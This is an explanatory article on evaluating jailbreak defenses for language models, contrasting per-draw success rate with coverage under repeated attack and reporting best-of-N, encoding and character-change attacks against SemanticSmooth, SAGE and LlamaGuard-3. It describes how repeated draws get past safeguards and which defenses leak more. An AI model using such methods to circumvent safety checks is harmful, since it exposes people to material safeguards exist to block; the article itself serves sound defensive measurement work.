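# Coverage and per-draw success in evaluating jailbreak defenses under repeated attack

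## What a draw, a per-draw success rate and coverage are

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to produce material its safeguards should have blocked, such as working instructions for a weapon or text for a harassment campaign. A jailbreak defense is anything a developer adds to make such prompts fail. To test a defense, researchers attack it with a fixed list of harmful requests, often many times, and record which attempts succeed.

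The same record of attempts yields two percentages. The per-draw success rate is the share of all attempts that get past the defense. Coverage is the share of requests that succeed at least once within a given number of attempts. A defense that blocks nearly every attempt has a low per-draw success rate, but its coverage may still be substantial if the attacker repeats each request many times.

### The parts of a test

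Each harmful request on the list is called a behavior. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark, contains 510 behaviors, of which 400 are text only and 110 include an image. They cover areas such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and disinformation.

The target is the language model that the defense protects. Some defenses change the target, mostly through further training. Others leave it unchanged and add something around it, such as a gate, which is a separate classifier that reads each request and blocks it or passes it on to the target. A self-check defense asks a language model, often the target itself, whether a request or an answer is harmful. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, attacked a self-check defense called SAGE. It wraps each request in an instruction to assess the request first, so the target screens its own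 input and answers in a single pass.

A draw is one attempt to elicit one behavior. The attacker sends one prompt to the defended system, the system returns one response, and a judge scores it. Two draws at the same behavior can have different results because a language model's output is normally somewhat random and the attacker may change the prompt between draws.

The judge is the model or person that decides whether the response counts as a successful jailbreak. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write it as a function that takes a request and its response and returns 0 or 1. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and found that 39 used a trained classifier as judge, 35 a language model, 14 a list of refusal phrases and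 13 human annotators, often in combination. Different judges might score the same response differently.

### The success table

Suppose a tester makes four draws at each of five behaviors and records the verdicts in a table with one row per behavior and one column per draw.

| Behavior | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Share of draws that succeed | At least one success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
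| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% | yes |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% | yes |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | no |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% | yes |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | no |

Five of the 20 cells hold a 1. The per-draw success rate is the mean of all the cells, which is 5/20, or 25%. Coverage is the fraction of rows that hold at least one 1. Rows A, B and D do, so coverage is 3/5, or 60%. This is the same as taking the maximum of each row and then averaging those maxima.

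The budget, written N, is the number of draws an attacker may make on each behavior, and a coverage figure means little without it. In the table, the attacker has broken only A after one draw, so coverage is 20%. The second draw adds D (40%), the third adds B (60%), and the fourth adds no new behavior. The per-draw rate after each of these draws is 20%, 30%, 27% and 25%. Further draws of the same attack can raise coverage but cannot lower it. Their only effect on the per-draw rate is to make it a steadier estimate of the same quantity.

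Each behavior has a success probability p, the chance that a single draw succeeds on it. The share of 1s in a behavior's row estimates p, but only roughly with four draws. For rows C and E, the defense may make success impossible, so that p is zero, or p may just be small. If p were 2%, four independent draws would all fail about 92% of the time, and the row would look the same as C. The breakable set consists of the behaviors whose p is above zero. Coverage approaches the size of that set as the budget grows, but a tester with a finite budget sees only the behaviors that have been broken so far.

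The per-draw rate alone does not determine coverage. Five 1s give the table a mean of 25% whether they sit in two rows, for a coverage of 40%, or one in each row, for a coverage of 100%.

Real tables are larger. Zhang and colleagues made 100 draws on each of 100 HarmBench behaviors for every combination of target, defense and attack they reported, so each table has 10,000 cells.

### One name for two numbers

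Published work rarely uses the terms "per-draw success rate" and "coverage" together. It uses "attack success rate" (ASR) for both. Wan and colleagues, who found an ASR in 66 of the 76 papers they examined, define it as the proportion of attempts that the judge scores as successful. Mazeika and colleagues likewise define it, for one behavior, as the share of test prompts that elicit the behavior, with one response to each prompt. This share is the average of a row, and the mean of the row averages is the per-draw rate when each row has the same number of draws.

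Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the other definition, which counts a request as a success if any of up to K responses passes the judge. They point out that the result is a fraction of requests, not of responses. This is coverage at a budget of K. Chouldechova and colleagues call the term "attack success rate" misleading because it suggests a fraction of attacks, while many studies compute a fraction of goals. In their reading of the literature, papers frequently defined the term ambiguously, and the accompanying code often left out the computation.

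This confusion has affected published comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize one in which Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their own attack and 31% for an older one, both on Llama 2 13B Chat. For their own attack, Huang and colleagues collected 392 responses per request (eight at each of 49 sampling settings) and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. The older attack got only one response per request. The 89% is therefore close to a coverage figure at a budget of 392, while the 31% comes from one draw. The newer attack may still be better, but these two numbers are not enough to establish that.

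The same critique includes a test without a jailbreak. An earlier study had sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat and reported that 31% succeeded at the first response. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each, with the model's randomness set high, and 83% succeeded at least once. The gap shows that the reported percentage can change a lot while the wording of the requests stays the same. It is not a clean measure of what repetition adds, because the judges were not identical, the sampling setting was unusual, and some of the requests are hardly harmful.

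ASR has another meaning in *The Great Pretender* (2026), where it falls with more evaluations, whereas coverage rises with more draws. The paper makes the test for each prompt stricter as the number of repeated evaluations rises from one to ten, which removes prompts that passed only by chance. This stricter rate measures how reliably a given prompt works, so it doesn't describe the success of an attacker who needs the answer only once.

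Some authors avoid the ambiguity by using separate labels. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses "Sample-ASR@1" for the success probability of a single draw and "ASR@N" for coverage at budget N.

A single-shot evaluation makes one draw per behavior and reports the share that succeed, which corresponds to one column of the table above. With one cell per row, the average of the cells equals the share of rows with a success. We can't tell from this data which of the other rows would have had a success on a second or fiftieth draw, so the evaluation estimates the per-draw rate but not coverage at any larger budget.

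Large current benchmarks still work in roughly this way. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, assume an attacker who submits one prompt and sees one response. They applied known types of jailbreak to 264 harmful requests, sent the results to eight models with publicly available weights, and found that 18.65% of responses under attack violated their content standard, against 11.08% for the unaltered requests. Each request could pass through more than one type of attack, but the headline figure is an average over responses, so it belongs with the per-draw rates. (Their report also speaks of "coverage", by which they mean the range of attack types and hazards that the benchmark includes.)

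Nguyen and colleagues give a small example of what a single column of results can miss. In their baseline run on Llama 2 7B, none of 50 plain harmful requests counted as a success under the judging procedure with the strictest design of their three, in which a language model checks for refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is. When they sampled 100 responses to each unchanged request at an ordinary sampling setting, half of the requests produced at least one response that the same kind of judge scored as a success. The true share may be lower, because some of the responses in that experiment were incoherent or off topic.

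### Where the terms come from

The term "coverage" comes from research on getting more correct answers out of a model. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models attempt the same mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times, and defined coverage as the fraction of problems that at least one attempt solved. Programmers already called this quantity pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults to repair, one model solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. A much smaller model, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

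Repetition did not always help. The Pythia models, an older family, solved none of the competition problems even with 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues note that, in principle, a model that gives every possible text some probability reaches full coverage with unlimited samples. In practice, what matters is coverage within a feasible number of attempts, and the same holds for an attacker. A behavior with a one-in-a-billion chance per draw is in the breakable set, but no attacker could realistically make enough draws to elicit it.

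Brown and colleagues paired coverage with precision, the ability to identify the correct answer among many wrong ones. A developer who wants a working program needs both coverage and precision.

Jailbreak researchers were already sampling repeatedly in 2023, when Huang and colleagues published the attack described above, which used 392 responses per request. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-of-N attack, which makes small random changes to the surface of a harmful request, sends it, and repeats with fresh changes until one draw succeeds or the budget of N draws runs out. The attacker needs no access to the model's internals and does not use failed attempts to shape the next prompt. Hughes and colleagues ran the attack on 159 HarmBench requests and checked by hand every response that their automated judge had flagged. They counted a request as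 broken if any draw succeeded, so their ASR is coverage.

| Target | One try, plain request | Best-of-N, 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 50% |

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 0.6% is one request out of 159, and coverage reached 41% after 100 draws. Within 10,000 draws, coverage reached 89% on GPT-4o and 52% on a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defense built into the model itself. Hughes and colleagues also fitted a power law to the rise in coverage to forecast it for larger numbers of draws.

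The one-try column uses the request in its plain wording, not one randomly altered draw, so the difference between the columns mixes the effect of trying again with the effect of altering the prompt. The success criterion also favored the attacker, because a response counted if it gave relevant harmful information, even if incomplete. Hughes and colleagues do describe most of the successes as comprehensive. The models tested date from 2024. Even with these caveats, a single try is a poor measure of safety against a patient attacker. Testing Gemini 1.5 Pro once per request would have recorded no failures, even though repeated attempts with altered prompts succeeded on half of the requests.

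Zhang and colleagues apply Brown's term "coverage" to defenses, using it for the share of behaviors that an attacker breaks within 100 draws. They point out that an attacker who can try N times gets the maximum of a row in the table, while safety results are usually means.

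## How per-draw success turns into coverage

It is easiest to get from the per-draw rate to coverage by starting with a single behavior. Suppose that every draw at this behavior succeeds with the same probability p, and that the draws are independent, so one result has no influence on the next. One draw fails with probability 1 − p. Two draws both fail with probability (1 − p)², and N draws all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case the attacker has broken the behavior, so the chance of at least one success is

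1 − (1 − p)^N

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, use this derivation for mathematics problems and jailbreaks alike.

The value of p depends on the behavior, the target, the defense, the attack and the judge. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* therefore treats each attempt as a fresh run of the whole chain from attacker to judge. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures and p can change. The formula also fails when the draws are not independent, for example because they are near copies of one another.

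The table gives the chance of at least one success for several values of p and N.

| p | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A defense that cuts p from 50% to 5% stops nine out of ten draws that used to succeed, but the column for 100 draws shows that the attacker's chance of getting the answer only falls from practically 100% to 99.4%. The cut does slow the attacker down. The average wait for a first success is 1/p draws, so it rises from two draws to 20, which is still well within the budget of 100.

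Further cuts to p have a much larger effect on coverage. At a p of 1% the attacker succeeds 63.4% of the time, and at 0.1% only 9.5% of the time. The drop happens around p = 1/N, where the attacker can expect one success in the whole budget. For small p, coverage depends almost entirely on the product of N and p, which is why similar values recur along the diagonals of the table. If a defense divides p by ten, the attacker needs about ten times as many draws for the same chance of success. This protects the behavior if the attacker can't make the extra draws.

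The chance that at least one of N draws breaks a behavior is at most N × p, the sum of the draws' separate chances. This limit, called the union bound, holds even when the draws aren't independent. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026), which concerns ways of sampling a model so that its attempts overlap less, uses it as a ceiling on what any such method can achieve. When p is 1/N and N is large, independent draws succeed at least once about 63.2% of the time, while the ceiling is 100%. An attacker might therefore do better than independent sampling by making draws that succeed in different cases. But if p is 0.1% on every draw, the chance that at least one of 100 draws succeeds can't exceed 10%, however the attacker arranges them.

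### Averaging over behaviors

A test set contains behaviors with different values of p. Expected coverage is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over these behaviors. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) expresses pass@k, the equivalent measure for problem solving, in the same way. Averaging p first and then applying the formula usually gives too high a value.

Take four behaviors with p at 50%, 5%, 0.1% and zero, and a defense that divides each of these by ten.

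| Behavior | p before | Broken within 100 draws | p after | Broken within 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | over 99.9% | 5% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 5% | 99.4% | 0.5% | 39.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 13.8% | 52.2% | 1.4% | 35.0% |

The defense cuts the per-draw rate by 90% and coverage by about a third. Nearly all of the drop in coverage comes from behavior 2, because the defense moved that behavior's p from well above 1/N to below it. Behavior 1's p started too high for a tenfold cut to matter, and behavior 3 was already hard to break.

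These are expected values. In a single run, each behavior either breaks or doesn't, so the observed coverage varies from run to run. Schaeffer and colleagues prefer "average success rate" to "coverage" because "coverage" suggests that each problem is either solved or unsolved after a given number of attempts.

### What the mean per-draw rate can tell us

Let m be the mean of p over all behaviors, which is the quantity that the per-draw rate estimates. Coverage at a budget of N always lies between two limits:

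m ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − (1 − m)^N

Both limits follow from the shape of the curve 1 − (1 − p)^N. As p rises, the curve climbs steeply at first and then flattens, so each further increase in p adds less. The curve is concave because its second derivative, −N(N − 1)(1 − p)^(N − 2), is never positive for p between 0 and 1.

By Jensen's inequality, the average height of a concave curve at several points is at most its height at the average point, which gives the upper limit. Coverage reaches this limit when all behaviors have the same p. The lower limit holds because a concave curve never drops below the straight line between its ends, which here are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The chance of success in N draws is therefore at least p, which also follows from the fact that N draws include the first one. With two or more draws, coverage equals the lower limit, m, only if every p is either 0 or 1.

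*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies Jensen's inequality to a closely related quantity, the chance that a group of attempts at one problem contains both a success and a failure. Extra variation in p around a fixed mean can only lower the expected value of that quantity too.

With a budget of 100 draws, a mean per-draw success rate of 5% is compatible with coverage anywhere from 5% to 99.4%, and a mean of 1% with coverage from 1% to 63.4%. The range becomes narrow only when the mean, m, is far below 1/N. With a mean of 0.01%, coverage can't exceed about 1%, so the low per-draw rate is good evidence of protection even against an attacker who uses all 100 draws.

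Measured coverage often falls well inside the range. Zhang and colleagues ran a best-of-N attack with random character changes on an undefended Gemma-2-9B, and 4.28% of draws succeeded. If every behavior had been equally easy to break, 100 draws would have broken about 98.7% of them. Measured coverage was 62%, so the chance of success must have varied a lot between behaviors.

The same gap appears when models write programs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested OpenAI's Codex model on 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. If every problem had had a 28.8% chance of being solved per sample, 100 samples would have solved practically all of them. The comparison is rough because the best sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, depends on the number of samples.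 But the chance of success did vary widely between problems. Three that Chen and colleagues print as examples had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A hundred independent samples would almost certainly solve the first two, but would solve the third only about 39% of the time.

Sampling temperature can also change the success probabilities of individual prompts without changing their mean. Chouldechova and colleagues estimated this probability for each of 100 harmful prompts at a series of temperatures. The average stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the individual probabilities took on a much wider mix of values. A plausible reason is that at very low temperature a prompt gets nearly the same response each time, so its p is close to 0 or 1. Higher temperatures produce values in between, which a repeat attacker can exploit.

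### Two defenses with the same per-draw rate

The two limits correspond to two imaginary defenses, each tested on 100 behaviors. Under defense A, every behavior has a p of 5%. Under defense B, attacks succeed on every draw for five behaviors and never succeed for the other 95. Both defenses have a per-draw success rate of 5%.

| | Per-draw rate | Coverage, N = 10 | Coverage, N = 20 | Coverage, N = 100 |
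|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 5% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 99.4% |
| Defense B | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

After 100 draws per behavior, an attacker facing defense A will usually have broken all or nearly all of the test set. Against defense B, the same attacker will have broken only the five behaviors that broke on the first draw, and more draws won't add any. Measured defenses are less extreme, but some resemble A and others resemble B.

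A single-shot evaluation can't reliably distinguish A from B, because it would find five successes under B and about five under A, with some random variation. A second round of draws would help. Under B, the same five behaviors would succeed again, while under A, mostly different ones would succeed, with an average of only 0.25 behaviors succeeding in both rounds.

B could still be the worse defense if its five open behaviors are the most dangerous requests in the set. Someone who wants one of them gets the answer on the first try under B, but needs 20 tries on average under A. Neither percentage reflects how dangerous each behavior is, because both count all behaviors equally.

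Ranking two defenses by per-draw rate can put them in the wrong order for a repeat attacker. A hypothetical defense C that gives every behavior a p of 2% looks much safer than B per draw, at 2% against 5%. But C's coverage passes B's at the third draw, and by the hundredth it is 86.7%, against 5% for B.

The ranking of attacks can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. In an experiment on GPT-4.1-mini, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* compared an attack based on random text changes with another method. The random changes succeeded less often with one attempt but more often with 15.

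Researchers who train models to solve problems face a similar difficulty. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) studies training that rewards a model for answers a program can check. It recommends reporting results at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 attempts, because success at one attempt and coverage over many attempts can move in opposite directions. A trained model might solve more problems at the first attempt but no longer solve some that the untrained model solved occasionally.

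### Estimating coverage from stored draws

In practice, testers don't know p. They have a row of stored results for each behavior, and the obvious way to estimate coverage at a budget of 10 is to check whether the first 10 draws contain a success. Chen and colleagues credit this approach to Kulal and colleagues (2019). The estimate can vary a lot because it depends heavily on which draws come first.

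Chen and colleagues instead generated more samples than the budget required and used all of them. Let M be the number of stored draws for a behavior, k the number of successes among them and N the budget (the k in "pass@k" is the budget, not the number of successes). The estimated chance of breaking the behavior within N draws is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(M, N) ways to choose N of the stored draws, and C(M − k, N) of these contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random selection contains no success. If there are fewer than N failures in the row, every selection must include a success and the estimate is 100%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) reads the estimate in the same way, as the probability that a randomly chosen subset of the stored runs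 contains a success.

Suppose a behavior has four successes in 100 stored draws, and the budget is 10. A selection of ten draws misses all four successes only if each of them is among the 90 draws left out. The probability of this is

(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × (87/97) = 0.652

and the estimated chance of a break is 34.8%. Multiplying fractions in this way also avoids the enormous numbers in the original formula (there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 draws from 100). Chen and colleagues published a short script that works term by term for the same reason.

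Chen and colleagues show that estimating p as k/M and putting it into the repeated-trial formula gives a coverage estimate that is too low on average. Here k/M is 4%, so the estimate is 1 − 0.96^10, or 33.5%. Concavity again explains the bias. The observed share k/M is sometimes above the true p and sometimes below it, and because the curve flattens as p rises, overestimates of p raise the coverage estimate less than underestimates lower it.

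The difference is small in this example but can be large when the budget is close to the number of stored draws. If the true p is 1% and a tester makes 100 draws to estimate coverage at 100, the shortcut gives about 47% on average, while the true chance is 63.4%. This error makes a defense look safer than it is, and it shrinks as the tester stores more draws, so two equally good defenses could get different scores just because one was tested with more draws.

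The exact formula has no such bias when the draws are independent and p is fixed. All N draws in any given set fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the formula averages over all possible sets, so its expected value is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^N.

A tester estimates coverage for a whole test set by applying the formula to each behavior and averaging the results, as Zhang and colleagues do for jailbreaks. In the success table from the first section, five behaviors had 3, 1, 0, 1 and 0 successes in four draws each. The formula gives 25% at a budget of one, 40% at two, 50% at three and 60% at four. The 25% and 60% match the per-draw rate and the coverage given in that section. Counting in the order the draws happened gave 20% after one draw and 60% after three, but those figures depend partly on luck.

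The formula can't estimate coverage at a budget larger than M. To do that, a tester has to assume a distribution for p, such as a Beta distribution. The formula is most useful when M is well above N. Chen and colleagues stored 200 samples per problem for budgets of up to 100. When M equals N, there is only one possible selection, so each behavior scores either 0 or 100%.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that the stored results must come from separate attempts. It criticizes running one program on many test cases and treating the test cases as samples. The same mistake in jailbreak testing would be to have a judge score one response 100 times and count the verdicts as 100 draws. Coverage could still be calculated from those verdicts, but it would not measure an attacker's chance of success in 100 tries.

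### Saturation and queries to first success

Coverage saturates and stops being informative once the attacker breaks almost every behavior. The total has little room left to rise, and a behavior that broke on 90 of 100 draws counts the same as one that broke on a single draw.

Zhang and colleagues found this when they compared two attacks on undefended models. One made random character changes to the request, while the other re-encoded it in a fixed form and sent the same prompt every time.

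| Target | Attack | Per-draw success | Coverage, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed encoding | 49.95% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Character changes | 11.32% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed encoding | 49.73% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Character changes | 17.39% | 92% |

On coverage alone the two attacks look almost equally strong, although the encoding attack succeeded about three to four times as often per draw.

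To measure this difference for each behavior, Zhang and colleagues report the expected number of queries to first success. If the tester shuffles the M stored draws of a behavior with k successes, the first success appears on average at position

(M + 1) / (k + 1)

The k successes divide the row into k + 1 stretches of failures, counting those before the first success and after the last. On average, each stretch contains (M − k)/(k + 1) failures. The first success comes immediately after the first stretch, so its expected position is one more than that average, which gives the formula.

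If an attack on a behavior succeeded in one of 100 stored draws, the expected wait for a success is 50.5 queries. The expected wait falls to 20.2 queries with four successes and to about two with 50. In the comparison above, the median wait across three targets, including Gemma-2-9B, was between 1.5 and 1.8 queries for the encoding attack and between 11.2 and 25.2 for the character changes.

The median covers only behaviors that broke at least once, since the others have no first success to wait for. A better defense can therefore have a lower median, which makes the attack look easier. Suppose three behaviors have 50, 10 and 1 successes in 100 draws. Their expected waits are about 2, 9.2 and 50.5 queries, so the median is 9.2. If a new defense blocks the third behavior completely and leaves the other two unchanged, the median drops to 5.6 queries.

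Defenses A and B show the same problem in a more extreme form. A typical behavior under A has five successes in 100 draws, so the expected wait for the first success is about 17 queries, while each broken behavior under B takes one query. A therefore looks much better than B on query count, although B looks better on coverage. Reports of query count need to include coverage, which shows how many behaviors the count describes.

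Testers can also avoid saturation by calculating coverage at a smaller budget from the same stored draws. If p is 50% for every behavior under one defense and 5% under another, coverage at 100 draws is nearly the same for both, but at 10 draws it is 99.9% for the first and 40.1% for the second.

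## What measured defenses do to each number

Zhang and colleagues measured coverage and per-draw success for three published defenses. SemanticSmooth rewrites a request several times and takes a vote, SAGE has the target assess the request as it answers, and LlamaGuard-3 is a gate. The targets were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, all with publicly available weights (the number before the B is the size in billions of parameters). The study used 100 behaviors with 100 draws on each, so coverage in percent equals the number of behaviors broken.

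Most of the results below come from the fixed-encoding attack, which sends the same prompt on every draw. Zhang and colleagues collected their data in several rounds, and results on the same test can differ by a few behaviors between rounds, so they compare defenses only within a round.

### SemanticSmooth

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, proposed to disrupt attacks by making several altered copies of the request, for example by paraphrasing, summarizing or translating it. The target answers each copy, and a judge inside the defense marks each answer as a refusal or not. The user gets one answer picked at random from whichever group is larger, refusals or non-refusals. Zhang and colleagues used five paraphrases.

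| Target | Defense | Per-draw success | Coverage, N = 10 | Coverage, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 49.95% | 87.8% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SemanticSmooth | 32.55% | 78.5% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 49.73% | 90.2% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SemanticSmooth | 33.09% | 75.9% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 51.73% | 82.0% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | SemanticSmooth | 2.75% | 18.5% | 54% |

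The defense stopped about a third of the draws that would otherwise have succeeded on Llama and Qwen, but an attacker with 100 draws succeeded on only two fewer behaviors on Llama and four fewer on Qwen. The median wait for a first success rose from 1.8 queries to 2.8 on Llama and 3.3 on Qwen. A single-shot evaluation would show the one-third reduction, but repeated attempts undo almost all of it.

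On Gemma, per-draw success fell by 95%, and coverage fell from 97% to 54%. The drop in per-draw success brought many behaviors close to one success in 100 draws, where coverage starts to fall. The typical broken behavior on Gemma had three successes in its 100 draws, compared with about 35 on Llama.

The vote itself can produce both results. Suppose each of the five copies has the same independent chance of giving a harmful answer, and the final answer is harmful when three or more of them do.

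| Chance per copy | Chance that the harmful side wins | Broken within 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 57.7% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 10.9% |

Without a vote, a behavior with a 5% chance per draw would be elicited at least once in 100 draws 99.4% of the time. A vote therefore protects against behaviors that are already hard to elicit and does almost nothing against easy ones. If the paraphrased copies succeeded less often on Gemma than on the other two targets, the vote would have widened the difference. This is only a possible explanation, and real copies of one request are unlikely to be fully independent.

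The results for the weaker attack, which makes random character changes, fit this pattern. Under that attack, SemanticSmooth cut Llama's per-draw rate from 11.32% to 3.69% and its coverage from 89% to 67%. SemanticSmooth's tiny effect on coverage in the first table is therefore specific to a strong attack on two particular targets.

Zhang and colleagues report a deviation that favored SemanticSmooth. The judge used in the defense's vote evaluates each answer together with the request, and in their runs it was given the request in plain wording even when the attack had encoded it. A deployed defense would have only the encoded version. The real defense may therefore protect less than it did in these runs, which strengthens the finding for Llama and Qwen but makes the Gemma result less certain. The Gemma result also depends on which judge scores the final responses, since a different one put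 coverage at 94%.

### SAGE and LlamaGuard-3 under the same attack

SAGE comes from *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), which reports that models often recognize a jailbreak and comply with it anyway. When asked to classify 500 sampled jailbreak prompts, Qwen2.5-7B correctly judged 84% to be harmful, but it resisted only 8% when given them as ordinary requests. SAGE's self-check instruction tries to close this gap by having the target examine the request's meaning, look for a harmful task inside a harmless-looking one, and then either refuse or help.

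Ding and colleagues report that SAGE stopped an average of 99% of attacks across seven jailbreak methods. One of their two measures, the share of responses that contained no refusal phrase, is per-draw.

LlamaGuard-3 runs separately from the target model. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced the approach, in which a fine-tuned language model classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe using a list of risks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the third version, built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Developers can use it on requests, responses or both. Zhang and colleagues used it only on requests, where it either returned a fixed refusal or forwarded the original prompt to the target.

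Against the fixed encoding on Llama-3.1-8B, the two defenses had nearly the same per-draw success rate.

| Defense | Per-draw success | Successful draws out of 10,000 | Behaviors broken | Average successes per broken behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.95% | 4,995 | 95 | 53 |
| SAGE | 4.69% | 469 | 67 | 7 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 5.13% | 513 | 13 | 39 |

An attacker with 100 draws on each behavior broke five times as many behaviors under SAGE as under the gate, although SAGE looks slightly better per draw.

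The difference comes from how the successes were distributed across behaviors. LlamaGuard-3 received the same prompt 100 times for each behavior and nearly always gave the same verdict. It passed the prompt on every draw for 10 behaviors, on some draws for four, and on none for 86. The attack succeeded at least once on 13 of the 14 behaviors whose prompts got through, and it succeeded many times on most of those because the target kept receiving the same prompt. Repeating the prompt did not help on the other 86.

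Under SAGE, every draw reached the target, which assessed the request anew each time. Successes were rare but spread across many behaviors, with a median of four per broken behavior. SAGE therefore resembles the previous section's hypothetical defense A, where every behavior has a small chance of breaking. The gate resembles defense B, where a few behaviors break easily and the rest never do.

SAGE also removed some coverage. On Llama, the number of broken behaviors fell from 95 to 67, and the drop was much larger on the other targets.

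| Target | Per-draw, no defense | Per-draw, SAGE | Coverage, no defense | Coverage, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.95% | 4.69% | 95% | 67% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.61% | 3.16% | 92% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.73% | 1.77% | 96% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.73% | 0.22% | 97% | 15% |

Under SAGE, the 70B model's per-draw success rate was about two thirds of the smaller Llama's, but its coverage was only a third as high because its successes were concentrated on fewer behaviors. The median was eight successes per broken behavior.

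These figures differ from the 99% that Ding and colleagues report because the attack was repeated. A single draw of the fixed encoding failed between 95% and 99.8% of the time under SAGE, which is consistent with their result.

Zhang and colleagues later corrected an error in their encoding, and two new runs of this test gave 61 and 59 instead of 67. Only 24 of the original 67 behaviors produced specific, usable detail. The large gap between SAGE and the gate also appeared only on Llama. In the later round with the corrected encoding, SAGE lost 59 behaviors on Llama, 17 on Qwen and 12 on Gemma, while the gate lost 9, 9 and 10.

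Under random character changes on Llama, SAGE lost three behaviors and the LlamaGuard-3 gate lost 16, because each new version of the prompt gave the classifier another chance to make a mistake. LlamaGuard-3 may be the worse defense against this attack, even though it is the better one against the other.

### Failed draws and blocked draws

Per-draw success and coverage differed more sharply in the later round on Gemma-2-9B. Attacks failed on 99.8% of draws against SAGE and 95.6% against the LlamaGuard-3 gate, so an attacker making one draw per behavior would succeed about 19 times as often against LlamaGuard-3. Yet over 100 draws, attacks succeeded at least once on 12 behaviors under SAGE and 10 under LlamaGuard-3. That difference is too small to rank the defenses on coverage, but SAGE's large per-draw advantage clearly did not carry over.

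A draw fails whenever the judge finds no successful jailbreak in the response, whatever the reason. A draw is blocked when the defense stops it before the target answers. The two failure rates therefore don't measure the share of attacks that each defense caught.

| Outcome on Gemma-2-9B, 10,000 draws | SAGE | LlamaGuard-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked with a fixed refusal | 0 | 9,254 |
| Reached the target and failed | 9,977 | 302 |
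| Reached the target and succeeded | 23 | 444 |

LlamaGuard-3 blocked 92.5% of draws, and the target's own behavior accounted for the remaining three points of its failure rate. SAGE has no separate component that could block draws, so it blocked none. Its 99.8% is the combined result of the target and the added instruction, so it doesn't measure how accurately SAGE screens requests.

A draw can fail without a refusal. In the main round on Llama-3.1-8B, about 32% of responses under SAGE opened with an explicit refusal and 5% succeeded. The other 64% or so did neither. Llama often wrote out the safety analysis it was told to perform, then neither declined the request nor carried it out. On Gemma, where most draws also failed, 97% of responses opened with a refusal.

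For a gate, the two kinds of count can also differ because some prompts that pass would have failed anyway. Under random character changes on Llama, LlamaGuard-3 passed 258 of 10,000 draws, across 53 behaviors. Only 23 of those draws succeeded, and they broke 16 behaviors. The number of behaviors with at least one draw that passes the gate is therefore an upper limit on coverage, and it can be much higher than the actual coverage.

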